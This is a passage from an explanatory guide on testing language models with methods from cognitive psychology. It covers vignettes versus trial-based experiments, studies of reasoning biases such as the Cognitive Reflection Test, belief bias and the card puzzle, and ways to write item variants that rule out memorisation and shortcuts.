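Burnell and colleagues deliberately classify what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. This lets them apply one taxonomy to systems that work in very different ways, but it fits poorly with their definition of reasoning, which normally excludes automatic pattern matching. If one system solves a set of problems by reasoning and another solves just as many by matching patterns, they get the same score. Keeping the test items private prevents systems from using memorised answers, but they can still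 use shortcuts.

The framework also came without a finished set of tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a $200,000 contest to design tests for the five faculties where the gap in testing was largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes the thinking behind the entry that won the executive-functions prize.

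### Matching a task to an ability

*Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure how well models form and revise beliefs about a changing environment. It splits this into seven abilities and adapts an established psychological test for each.

In the test of belief updating, the model repeatedly chooses between two options. In the easy version, one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through the two swap without notice. A model that updates its beliefs will soon change its choice. In the test of what Li and colleagues call meta-reflection, the rewards swap at regular intervals, for example after every two trials, and the model has to notice the pattern and switch before it loses. A model that only reacts to losses can do well on the first test but will always switch one trial late on the second.

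Researchers can adjust the numbers in these tests, so knowing a test's format doesn't reveal the right choices. They can also make the tests harder as models improve. Li and colleagues tested sixteen models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, and found that the models were particularly weak at meta-reflection. They also tested Centaur, a model further trained on data from human psychology experiments, and found that it did no better than the model it was built from. They take this as evidence that their tests resist contamination. The result is suggestive, but Centaur was trained to choose as people do, which is different from choosing well.

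Researchers can disagree about which ability a test measures, even when the test is old. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, participants match cards by colour, shape or number according to a hidden rule that changes without warning. Li and colleagues use it to measure decision-making, but they note that other researchers have used it to measure cognitive flexibility, which Burnell and colleagues list under executive functions. The same score could therefore appear under different headings in two profiles, so a report should name the task as well as the ability.

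### Twelve vignettes

Once researchers have chosen an ability to test, they have to choose between a vignette (a short written scenario followed by a question) and a trial-based experiment (many generated trials). Binz and Schulz tried both on GPT-3. Their results are outdated as a description of what language models can do, but they remain one of the clearest comparisons of the two methods.

Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 twelve vignettes from well-known studies. One was Wason's card puzzle, a version of which Arkoudas later gave to GPT-4. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must one turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the answer is A and 7. Most people choose A and 4, but GPT-3 answered correctly.

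Binz and Schulz counted an answer to a vignette as human-like if it was either correct or a mistake that people commonly make. GPT-3 gave six correct answers and made six common mistakes, so all twelve of its answers counted as human-like. Where a vignette had only those two kinds of option, Binz and Schulz added a third that was neither. The standard is still lenient. If every vignette had three such options, a program that guessed at random would give about eight human-like answers out of twelve. However, the probability that it would give twelve is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, so luck is an unlikely explanation for GPT-3's result.

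Memory is a much better explanation. The vignettes are famous, and texts that discuss them usually give both the correct answer and the typical mistake. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, stress that human-like answers need not come from human-like thinking, since a model may be repeating what people have written. Binz and Schulz had raised this possibility themselves.

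Small changes to the vignettes also caused GPT-3 to make mistakes. When the cards were listed as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. In another vignette, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green, and a cab has an accident. GPT-3 answered the original question well, but when asked for the probability that the cab was black, it said 20%. It had also answered questions about which of several poisonous and harmless pills caused a death. When the problem was instead about objects that turn a machine on or off, it got some questions wrong and contradicted itself.

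These failures are evidence that GPT-3 did not solve the original problems by general reasoning, but they don't show how it did solve them. In both orders of the card puzzle, it chose A and whichever card came last, so it may have relied partly on position. Two orders are too few to tell, but testing all 24 with several different letters and numbers would show whether GPT-3 was more likely to choose a card when it came last.

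Hagendorff and colleagues report that human-like biases had largely disappeared in the models of 2023 and 2024, including on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that GPT-3 had failed. They suggest that the newer models may reason better, or that the tests may have leaked into their training data. Either could produce a perfect score on the original vignettes, so such a score from a current model would be nearly uninformative.

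### Gambles and slot machines

For their trial-based experiments, Binz and Schulz wrote programs that turned psychological tasks into text. GPT-3 made a choice and, in some tasks, received the outcome before choosing again. Binz and Schulz then analysed its choices with the statistical methods that psychologists use to analyse human choices.

The simplest task was to choose between two gambles. It included more than 13,000 problems, and the measure of performance was regret, the expected value of the better option minus that of the chosen one. For example, choosing a certain $50 over a 60% chance of $100 has a regret of $10. GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people, and three smaller models in the same family did no better than chance.

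Binz and Schulz also tested GPT-3 for six biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in people, and it showed three of them. For instance, its preferences changed when the same choice was described in terms of losses instead of gains. Binz and Schulz argue that generated prompts keep their trial-based experiments out of the training data. That argument is weaker for the biases, because those tests used Kahneman and Tversky's own pairs of problems, which are at least as famous as the vignettes.

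The horizon task shows more clearly what a trial-based experiment can add. In each game, the participant chooses between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. The researcher dictates the first four choices to control what the participant has seen. The participant then gets either one free choice or six, and knows how many. Information about the machines is useful only if there are later choices to apply it to, so a participant who explores sensibly should explore more in games with six free choices.

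People explore in two ways, and the forced choices make it possible to measure each separately. In some games, the participant has seen one machine three times and the other once. Directed exploration, which aims to gain information, means choosing the less familiar machine more often in long games than in short ones. In other games, the participant has seen each machine twice, so neither is more informative. Random exploration means that choices in these games depend less on the payouts when the game is long. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) confirmed both effects in pooled data from 1,392 people.

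Binz and Schulz tested for these effects with a statistical model of the first free choice. For the games with equal information, the model is:

P(choose J) = σ(*w*₁*d* + *w*₂*h* + *w*₃*dh* + *b*)

Here *d* is the average payout seen from machine J minus the average from machine F, and *h* is 0 in short games and 1 in long ones. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and *b* is a constant. The weight *w*₁ measures how strongly payouts guide choices in short games, and *w*₃ measures how much this changes in long ones. A negative *w*₃ therefore indicates random exploration that depends on the horizon. In the games with unequal information, the less familiar machine takes the place of J, and a positive *w*₂ indicates directed exploration.

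For GPT-3, *w*₁ was 0.18 and *w*₃ was not distinguishable from zero, at −0.02. Leaving *w*₂ and *b* aside, if J has a five-point advantage, GPT-3 has a 71% chance of choosing it in a short game and a 69% chance in a long one. GPT-3 apparently ignored how many choices remained. In the games with unequal information, *w*₂ was −0.15 with an uncertainty of 0.27, so GPT-3 showed no directed exploration either.

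Yet GPT-3 scored better than the people did, with an average regret of 2.72 compared with their 3.24. It started the long games with less regret because it chose the machine that looked better, whereas people sacrificed some reward at the start and improved more as the game went on. Six choices were too few for that improvement to make up for the early loss. A benchmark that reported only regret would have ranked GPT-3 above people without showing that it didn't explore strategically.

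Binz and Schulz credit GPT-3 with a rudimentary form of random exploration because *w*₁ was positive. This seems too generous, since a positive *w*₁ shows only that higher payouts made a choice more likely. They also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, so the same prompt should always have produced the same choice. Any apparent noise must have come from details of the prompt that the statistical model left out.

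The same doubt can arise about people, and Luo and colleagues tested it by training neural networks to find patterns in human choices that a simple statistical model might mistake for noise. The networks predicted 81% of first free choices in short games and 73% in long ones, about the same gap as with the simple model. At least some of the extra variability in people's choices in long games therefore seems to be real randomness.

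Binz and Schulz ran the horizon task with twelve different prompts to test whether the results depended on wording. GPT-3 outperformed people with eleven of them and never explored more in long games than in short ones. With three of the prompts that described investment funds instead of a casino, it favoured the more familiar option even more strongly. Its failure to explore strategically thus depended much less on wording than its answer to the card puzzle did.

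### Spaceships and wine casks

The next task, the two-step task, tests whether someone plans ahead or just repeats what worked. The participant chooses a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The spaceship reaches the chosen planet 70% of the time and the other planet 30%. The participant then trades with one of two aliens on that planet and receives treasure or junk.

Suppose that someone chooses the ship to X, lands on Y by accident and finds treasure. A model-free learner repeats whatever choice came before a reward, so it takes the ship to X again. A model-based learner uses its knowledge of how the environment works (the "model", which is unrelated to language models). It takes the ship to Y, because that ship is more likely to get it back to Y. The two strategies predict different choices whenever a ship misses its intended destination.

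| Last journey | Model-free learner's next choice | Model-based learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Intended planet, treasure | Same ship more likely | Same ship more likely |
| Intended planet, junk | Same ship less likely | Same ship less likely |
| Other planet, treasure | Same ship more likely | Same ship less likely |
| Other planet, junk | Same ship less likely | Same ship more likely |

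People show a mixture of the two. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), they rely less on the model-based strategy when something else occupies their working memory, which suggests that this strategy takes effort. In 200 runs of 20 rounds each, GPT-3 followed the model-based pattern in both rows that matter. When Binz and Schulz replaced the spaceships with a magic carpet, GPT-3 again switched after an accidental reward, but the other effect was no longer statistically significant.

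Binz and Schulz conclude that GPT-3 took a deliberate, model-based approach. In the preprint, they note that this conflicts with its answers to the Cognitive Reflection Test, where it gave the intuitive wrong answer every time. The two tests may measure different things, even though both are described as tests of deliberation.

A simpler rule could also explain the spaceship result. The choices were labelled with the names of the planets, so GPT-3 could have followed the rule "after treasure on Y, say Y, and after junk on Y, say X". This rule produces the model-based pattern in all four rows, even if GPT-3 learned nothing about where the ships usually go. Giving the ships arbitrary names, such as red and blue, would test this explanation, because the participant would then have to learn from experience which ship usually goes where.

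The last experiment compared seeing with doing. GPT-3 read which of the substances A, B and C were in each of 20 wine casks, and was then told how the substances were related. In one condition, A caused both B and C, and in the other, B caused A, which caused C. GPT-3 then had to estimate how many of 20 new casks would contain C, given either that somebody had observed B in them or that somebody had added it.

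| Causal structure | After observing B | After adding B |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B and C | C more likely | No change |
| B causes A, and A causes C | C more likely | C more likely |

In the first structure, finding B suggests that A is present, and A produces C. Adding B by hand gives no information about A, just as moving the needle gives no information about the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(B) to mean that someone brings B about. In his notation, P(C | B) is greater than P(C), but P(C | do(B)) equals P(C). In the second structure, B produces A however it got into the cask, so P(C | B) and P(C | do(B)) are equal.

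With the first structure, GPT-3 got both of these predictions right, although it failed to lower its estimate when B was absent. It made the same predictions with the second structure, so it had apparently ignored what it was told about the causes. Binz and Schulz conclude that its success with the first structure was probably an accident. They could tell this only because they ran both conditions. GPT-3 had also answered the vignettes about causes correctly, so it would have seemed a competent causal reasoner if they had tested it only on those.

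### Newer models on slot-machine tasks

Binz and Schulz later helped turn tasks like these into a larger set of tests called CogBench. Other researchers have studied whether models that write out their reasoning explore better than GPT-3 did. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with and without written reasoning, and compared them with people who did the same tasks.

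In the simpler task, two slot machines kept the same average payout for ten rounds. Models that reasoned first showed about as much directed and random exploration as people did, so the weakness Binz and Schulz found in GPT-3 is not a permanent feature of language models. In the harder task, the payouts of four machines drifted over 300 rounds, so a good player had to return now and then to machines that had paid poorly. Reasoning helped here too, but the models still explored less effectively than people, who had the lowest regret.

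These were small or early reasoning models, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and the results on the harder task may not hold for the models of late 2026. Slot-machine tasks also test only part of what psychologists mean by exploration. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) adds a third kind, empowerment, which means choosing actions that open up further possibilities, and tests it with a game in which players combine known elements to create new ones. Testing a model only on slot machines therefore shows only how well it explores when choosing between uncertain rewards.

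### Which experiment suits which claim

The right experiment depends on what the researcher wants to be able to say afterwards.

| Claim | Suitable experiment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model can solve this kind of puzzle | Many newly written vignettes | Writing items that differ in more than names |
| The model uses a certain piece of information, such as which thing causes which | Generated items in conditions that differ only in that information | Working out what each rival explanation predicts |
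| The model learns or explores in a certain way | Trial-based experiment with feedback | Thousands of choices and a statistical model to analyse them |
| The model matches people across many abilities | Several private tasks for each ability, with a human sample | Recruiting people and keeping the tasks secret |
| The model can do a certain job | The job itself | Expert judges, and little insight into why it fails |

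Experiments differ greatly in how many responses they need from the model. Twelve vignettes take twelve prompts, while the main version of the two-step task took 8,000 choices (200 runs of 20 rounds, with two choices per round). Repeating an experiment with twelve wordings takes twelve times as many responses. But *Running cognitive evaluations* (2023) is right that giving a model a psychological test is often fairly easy and that interpreting the result is the hard part. A small experiment that leaves three possible explanations can take more work in the end than a larger one.

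Vignettes are still an easy way to find hypotheses, such as the one about the order of the cards. They are also the natural choice for abilities that involve short texts, such as understanding what a speaker implies. Trial-based experiments suit abilities that show up over time, such as learning from feedback. Turning a question about a single inference into a game of 300 rounds would only add demands on memory and attention.

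The researcher also has to decide whether the claim is about the model or about people. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) distinguishes research on the models themselves from research that uses them as theories of human thought or as stand-ins for human participants. GPT-3's sensitivity to gains and losses is a fact about GPT-3 whatever its origin, but it is much weaker evidence about how people acquire the same bias if Kahneman and Tversky's work was in the training data. For anyone who wants to replace people in surveys, the most important result is that GPT-3 lacked three of the six biases, so it would have misrepresented those people.

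Before paying for thousands of replies, a researcher can write a short program for each rival explanation and run it through the task. Binz and Schulz did this for model-free and model-based learning and confirmed that the two produce different patterns. A third program, which named the last planet again if it had found treasure there and the other planet if it had found junk, would have produced the same pattern as the model-based learner. If they had included that program, they could have noticed the overlap and renamed the spaceships before testing GPT-3.

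## Using the known errors of human reasoning as tests

A program that implements an explanation of reasoning predicts wrong answers as well as right ones, and the wrong ones are often more informative. Suppose two pupils each get six out of ten subtractions right. One makes scattered mistakes, while the other answers 26 to 52 − 38 and 43 to 71 − 34, apparently by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. A teacher who notices this can predict that the second pupil will answer 44 to 63 − 27, which would be impossible from the score of 60% alone.

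Psychologists have spent decades collecting questions on which most people make the same mistake. An answer can be correct, the usual human mistake, or some other mistake. A model that keeps making the usual mistake may be taking the same shortcut as people, while one that makes other mistakes is failing for a different reason. Binz and Schulz sorted GPT-3's answers to famous vignettes in a similar way, but later researchers wrote new items, which makes the errors easier to interpret.

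### The Cognitive Reflection Test

The Cognitive Reflection Test has three questions, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 by itself. If the total is *T* and the difference is *D*, the ball costs (*T* − *D*)/2, or 5 cents. The tempting answer, *T* − *D*, is always double the right one, so it is easy to recognise someone who has only subtracted.

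The second question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The answer is five minutes, not 100. The third question is how long a patch of lily pads takes to cover half a lake if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake in 48 days. The answer is 47 days, not 24.

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) used 50 new versions of each question. In one, bats take 60 days to fill a cave. They gave the questions to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and to 455 people, each of whom answered a few. The table shows the results for people and four of the models.

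| | Correct | Usual human mistake | Other mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The small model GPT-3-curie was more accurate than the much more capable davinci-003, but nearly all of its correct answers were to the machine question. Repeating the most frequent number in that question gives the right answer, and curie tended to repeat numbers on the other questions too. Davinci-003 interpreted the questions well enough to give the intuitive but wrong answers, and did so more often than people.

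The team also wrote 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where a whale's gills are. A model might accept the assumption only because it lacks the information that whales have no gills. So whenever a model accepted a false assumption, the team asked it about the underlying fact in a new session, and counted the original answer as the usual mistake only if the model got the fact right. Davinci-003 made the usual mistake on 72% of these questions and people on 64%. ChatGPT-4 identified the false assumption 88% of the time, compared with 26% for people.

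In another test, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) examined what was causing davinci-003's errors by removing the words "more than" from the price questions, so that simple subtraction gave the right answer. Davinci-003 then got all of them right. It also got 98% of the growth questions right once they no longer mentioned doubling. It had apparently been doing the same easy calculation whether or not the question required it.

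### Why the errors disappeared

One of the two main explanations Hagendorff and colleagues considered for ChatGPT's success is that it wrote out its working, as it did in 97% of version 3.5's answers and 85% of version 4's. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). A language model computes each word in a single pass through its network, which resembles System 1. But each pass also takes in the text the model has written so far, so the model can use that text as people use a notepad.

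To test this, the team made the older model show its working and stopped the newer ones from doing so. When davinci-003 was told to use algebra, its correct answers rose from 5% to 28% and the usual mistakes fell from 80% to 29%. Other mistakes rose from 15% to 43%, because it often set up or solved the algebra wrongly. When told to give the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before. ChatGPT-4's correct answers dropped from 95% to 88%, and the usual mistake reappeared in 10% of its answers. Showing its working therefore helps a model avoid the usual mistakes, but the ChatGPT models avoided most of them without it.

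The other explanation is that ChatGPT had seen many similar questions in training. The team gave davinci-003 solved examples before each question. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on the machine questions after two examples, and from 12% to 92% on the growth questions after seven. On the price questions, it reached 78% after about 30 examples. The model could have improved without reasoning about growth or prices, since subtracting one from the number of days solves every growth question in the set.

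No such formula works for the questions with false assumptions, and Hagendorff and colleagues think practice is a less likely explanation for those. But ten solved examples raised davinci-003's accuracy on them from 18% to more than 64%. The examples could have taught it to look for something wrong with the question. OpenAI has published too little about ChatGPT's training to settle the matter.

### Mistakes that people don't make

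*Do Large Language Models reason like us?* reports a similar comparison by Yax and colleagues, who wrote new versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test and the Linda problem. In the Linda problem, people read about a woman with strong political views. Many judge it more likely that she is a bank clerk and a feminist than that she is a bank clerk, which can't be right because every feminist bank clerk is a bank clerk.

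They also found that older models gave senseless answers, later ones made human-like mistakes, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than people. But the questions people found hardest were not always the hardest for the models, which is a reason to doubt that people and models solve them the same way. When the team retested ChatGPT and GPT-4 a few months later, their results had changed, sometimes for the worse.

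Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, found even less resemblance to people. They gave seven models twelve classic problems about logic and probability, ten times each. They also read the models' explanations to distinguish sound reasoning from right answers reached by accident.

| | Right, sound reasoning | Right, faulty reasoning | Usual human mistake | Other mistake |
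|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 12% | 4% | 15% |
| Claude 2 | 55% | 10% | 13% | 22% |
| Bard | 36% | 23% | 8% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 4% | 22% | 44% |

About two fifths of the right answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, came with faulty reasoning. The usual human mistakes made up at most about 37% of any model's wrong answers. Many of the other wrong answers were slips in arithmetic or logic. In one case, Bard correctly explained why two letters needed checking and then named only one.

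This seems to conflict with the 80% rate of usual mistakes that Hagendorff and colleagues found in davinci-003, but how human a model's errors look depends partly on the test. Hagendorff's questions each have one very tempting wrong answer, and davinci-003 usually replied with a short phrase. The models in the later study wrote longer explanations, and several of the problems required calculations with probabilities, so there were many more ways to go wrong.

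Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also found that the same model could be right in one run and wrong in the next, which they call a further kind of irrationality. This inconsistency matters to anyone who relies on the answers, but it is harder to judge whether people differ from models in this respect, because researchers normally ask a person such a question only once. A person asked ten times would remember their earlier answers, while a model starts each new session without them.

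### Belief bias

Another common error is belief bias, in which people judging whether an argument is valid are swayed by whether they believe its conclusion. Syllogisms can be used to show this. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives examples of syllogisms in which logic and belief conflict. "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is invalid. "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk" has a false conclusion but is valid.

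To separate logic from belief, researchers use all four combinations. Here are invented results for two models:

| Argument | Model A accepts | Model B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 95% | 75% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 70% | 75% |
| Invalid, believable | 50% | 25% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 15% | 25% |

Accepting a valid argument is correct, and so is rejecting an invalid one. Model A's accuracy is therefore (95 + 70 + 50 + 85)/4 = 75%, and Model B's is also 75%. The effect of logic is the average acceptance of valid arguments minus that of invalid ones:

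- Model A: (95 + 70)/2 − (50 + 15)/2 = 50 points
- Model B: (75 + 75)/2 − (25 + 25)/2 = 50 points

The effect of belief is the average acceptance of believable conclusions minus that of unbelievable ones:

- Model A: (95 + 50)/2 − (70 + 15)/2 = 30 points
- Model B: (75 + 25)/2 − (75 + 25)/2 = 0 points

The models are equally accurate and equally sensitive to logic, but only A's answers are influenced by whether the conclusion is believable. A is right 90% of the time when logic and belief agree and 60% of the time when they conflict. B is therefore the better choice for checking an argument for a surprising conclusion.

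*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment on five models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. A content effect, such as belief bias, is any influence of a problem's subject matter on how well someone handles its logic. The researchers wrote new items and gave them to both the models and people.

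People and all five models did better on syllogisms when logic and belief agreed. Their main error was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. People, GPT-3.5 and two of the PaLM models were more sensitive to logic when the conclusion was unbelievable, while the other two models showed about the same bias either way. Detecting this difference required testing all four combinations of validity and believability. On a much easier task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", content had no significant effect on accuracy.

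A poorly designed comparison may measure something other than belief. Poddar and colleagues subtracted accuracy on arguments where logic and belief conflict from accuracy on those where they agree. By this measure, 12 of their 14 models were biased, the strongest by less than 2 points and the weakest by up to 47. But only 38 of their 160 arguments had believable conclusions, partly because the team counted arguments with nonsense words such as "blargs" as unbelievable. Their totals imply 18 valid and 20 invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and 58 valid and 64 invalid ones without. A program that called every argument invalid without reading it would be right on 64 of the 82 arguments counted as agreeing and 20 of the 78 counted as conflicting, which would give it a "belief bias" of 52 points.

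The strongest models' small gaps are also less impressive than they look. With equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting arguments, a model with accuracy *a* can't have a gap of more than 2(1 − *a*). At 99% accuracy, the gap can be at most 2 percentage points, even if belief causes every mistake. For these models, the share of errors that falls on conflicting arguments is a more useful measure.

A contest in 2026 avoided the problem of unequal groups by balancing its 960 syllogisms across the four combinations. Its score rewarded both accuracy and a small effect of belief. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the contest and one of the entries.

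### What wrong cards reveal

Content also affects Wason's card puzzle, which GPT-3 solved only in its familiar order. People do much better at it when the rule makes sense, such as a rule that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Lampinen and colleagues found this advantage in both people and models, although it was only marginally significant in two of the models.

People and the models differed more in their wrong choices. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions. The models did this less and were more likely to pick a card the rule doesn't apply to, such as the person drinking soda. The team had adjusted the models' scores for how likely each answer was to appear regardless of the question. Without that adjustment, some models' errors looked more like people's, so researchers should check claims about error patterns under more than one way of scoring.

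Why do people pick the cards that the rule mentions? Wason's explanation was confirmation bias, a tendency to look for cases that fit the rule. A later one is matching bias, a tendency to pick whatever the rule names. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated the two by putting "not" into the rules, a method that psychologists had used on people. Take a rule about cards with prime numbers on one side and letters on the other:

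| If the number is prime, the letter is... | Correct letter to turn over | Confirmation bias predicts | Matching bias predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowercase | B | b | b |
| not lowercase | b | B | b |

The two biases lead to the same mistake under the first rule but to different choices under the second, where matching happens to give the correct answer.

OpenAI's small reasoning model gpt-oss-20b was tested on rules about what people must do, such as a nurse wearing gloves. It chose the confirming card 53% of the time when the second half of the rule was positive, but only 8% of the time when it was negative. Confirmation bias should produce the same mistake in both cases, so matching is the better explanation. On arbitrary rules, however, the reasoning models chose the confirming card somewhat more often when the rule was negative, which matching can't explain.

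All four reasoning models did much better on rules about what people must do than on arbitrary rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 100% on the rules about duties and 70% on the arbitrary ones, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 99% and 60%. At least some models therefore still show this content effect when they write out their reasoning. However, the rules about duties were also more sensible than the arbitrary ones, so the study doesn't show whether the word "must" helped or just the familiar subject matter.

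### Biases that remain in reasoning models

The most direct test of whether longer reasoning removes biases is Kraishan's *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (October 2026), which tested seven models from four families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, on 30 management vignettes covering six biases. Each vignette came in two versions that differed only in something that should not affect the answer, such as an unrelated number. The models answered on a scale, and the bias score was the shift in the answer between versions divided by the scale's length. The score was positive if the answer shifted in the same direction as people's answers do.

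Of the six biases, only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself, clearly ran in the human direction. It appeared in all seven models and moved the answers by an average of 16% of the scale. Framing, the effect of describing the same choice as a gain or a loss, moved them by 34% in the opposite direction from people's. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and a reluctance to abandon failing projects also ran opposite to the human direction in every model, but the effects varied too much across vignettes to be conclusive. The sixth bias, judging events by how easily examples come to mind, was small and inconsistent.

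Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning. More reasoning didn't reliably help either, although Kraishan could test this only over a limited range. He set a maximum reasoning length through the program that passed on the requests, but GPT-5.1 wrote the same amount at every setting above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 often exceeded the limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more when allowed to, up to an average of 620 tokens (words or parts of words), and its biases did not shrink.

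The reversals need to be repeated before anyone builds on them, because they come from five vignettes for each bias and no people answered those vignettes. The earlier study that created the vignettes found biases in the human direction. Scoring the wrong end of the scale as human would also make a bias look reversed in every model, and testing people on the same vignettes would reveal that mistake.

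Other studies have found mixed results. *DERELAB* (2026) tested for confirmation bias when models had to revise a belief in light of contrary evidence, and found it in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. Extended reasoning suppressed it in Qwen3-32B. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) rated OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as more rational than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1 as slightly less rational than its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. These results show that written reasoning doesn't automatically remove biases, but it is still unclear how biased the newest models are, since none of these are the strongest models of late 2026.

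A model can also show a bias in one language and largely avoid it in another. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, turned the card puzzle into a question about an airline agent checking passports. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right at least 93% of the time in English, Hebrew and Russian. GPT-4o was right about 85% of the time in English but only 45% in Russian, where people scored 49%. Claude and Gemini made more mistakes overall on two questions about how common certain words and letters are, whereas GPT-4o was right more than 90% of the time on both in Russian. But the team asked the same few questions dozens of times, so each result applies to only one question.

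### When a famous bias vanishes

A model can avoid a well-known human error because the puzzle was in its training data. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found signs that this was true of some models they tested. One of their problems was the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game show contestant should switch doors after the host reveals a goat. GPT-4 named the puzzle in nine of ten runs of the classic version and in none of the runs of a version reworded to make it easier for people. The easier version helped the models in only one of three such pairs of problems. Clearer wording would presumably help a model that worked out each answer from scratch, as it helps people, but not one that remembered the classic version.

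Telling a model to ignore what it remembers is a weak remedy, because an instruction can't undo the effects of training. Grander and colleagues instructed the models to treat each question as previously unseen, but the answers don't show whether the models did so.

An error that persists on a famous test is usually better evidence about how a model reasons than one that has disappeared. Many texts explain the card puzzle, so if a model still fails on arbitrary rules, a lack of examples can't be the cause. The failure suggests that whatever the model learned from those texts doesn't carry over to new rules.

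A model could also learn that the obvious answer to this kind of question is wrong. It would then avoid the usual mistake without doing the reasoning, and make a new mistake whenever the obvious answer is right. Kraishan offers overcorrection of roughly this sort as one possible interpretation of the reversed biases. An easy test is to change the bat-and-ball puzzle so that the two cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1, rather than $1 more than the ball. The ball then costs 10 cents, and a model that answers 5 cents is probably recalling the original puzzle.

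## Writing variants and controls that rule out memory and shortcuts

The altered bat-and-ball puzzle works because a model that repeats the memorized answer to the original gives a different answer from one that does the arithmetic. Researchers can write such items for almost any test if they first work out how a participant could succeed without the ability being tested. Oscar Pfungst did this with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to know arithmetic, and his investigation is still a good example to follow.

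### Clever Hans as a procedure

Pfungst's method was essentially to list the other ways the behaviour could arise, and then build a condition in which each would fail. Many observers suspected that the trainer was deliberately passing Hans the answers, and anyone who questioned Hans might also have given the answer away by accident.

| How Hans might get the answer | Condition in which this should fail | Result |
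|---|---|---|
| His trainer signals it | The trainer is absent | Hans succeeded |
| Whoever asks the question gives it away | The questioner doesn't know the answer | Hans failed |
| He reads it in the questioner's face | Hans can't see the face | Hans failed |

Clever Hans could answer without his trainer present, but this only ruled out help from the trainer. He failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, which showed that he was getting answers from the questioner, possibly by listening to their voice. Hiding the questioner's face showed that he relied on sight instead.

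Mitchell uses the case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, her write-up of the 2025 lecture, to illustrate one of six principles for testing AI systems. Mitchell published the principles in *AI Magazine* in 2026. In brief, they are:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in machines.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for the alternatives.
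3. Write new variations of the test items.
4. Be curious about how the system produces its answers.
5. Distinguish what a system can do from what it shows on a test.
6. Analyse the errors, and take negative results seriously.

### Five kinds of variant

A test might include the question "A meeting planned for Wednesday moves two days later. When is it now?", with the options (a) Thursday, (b) Friday and (c) Saturday. A model could answer correctly because it has seen the question before, because it tends to choose (b), or because it has memorized the usual order of the week. Each variant below rules out one of these explanations.

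| Variant | Example | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| New surface content | A concert planned for March moves two months later | Memory of the original question |
| Reordered options | (a) Friday, (b) Saturday, (c) Thursday | A preference for one position |
| Paraphrase | The meeting was going to be on Wednesday but will take place two days after that | Reliance on particular words |
| Irrelevant addition | The meeting will last three hours | A habit of using every number |
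| Counterfactual rule | In this calendar, the days run Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Saturday, Tuesday, Sunday, Thursday | Reliance on the familiar order |

Under the counterfactual rule, the correct answer is Saturday. A model that falls back on the ordinary week will still output Friday, so that answer also shows why the model got it wrong.

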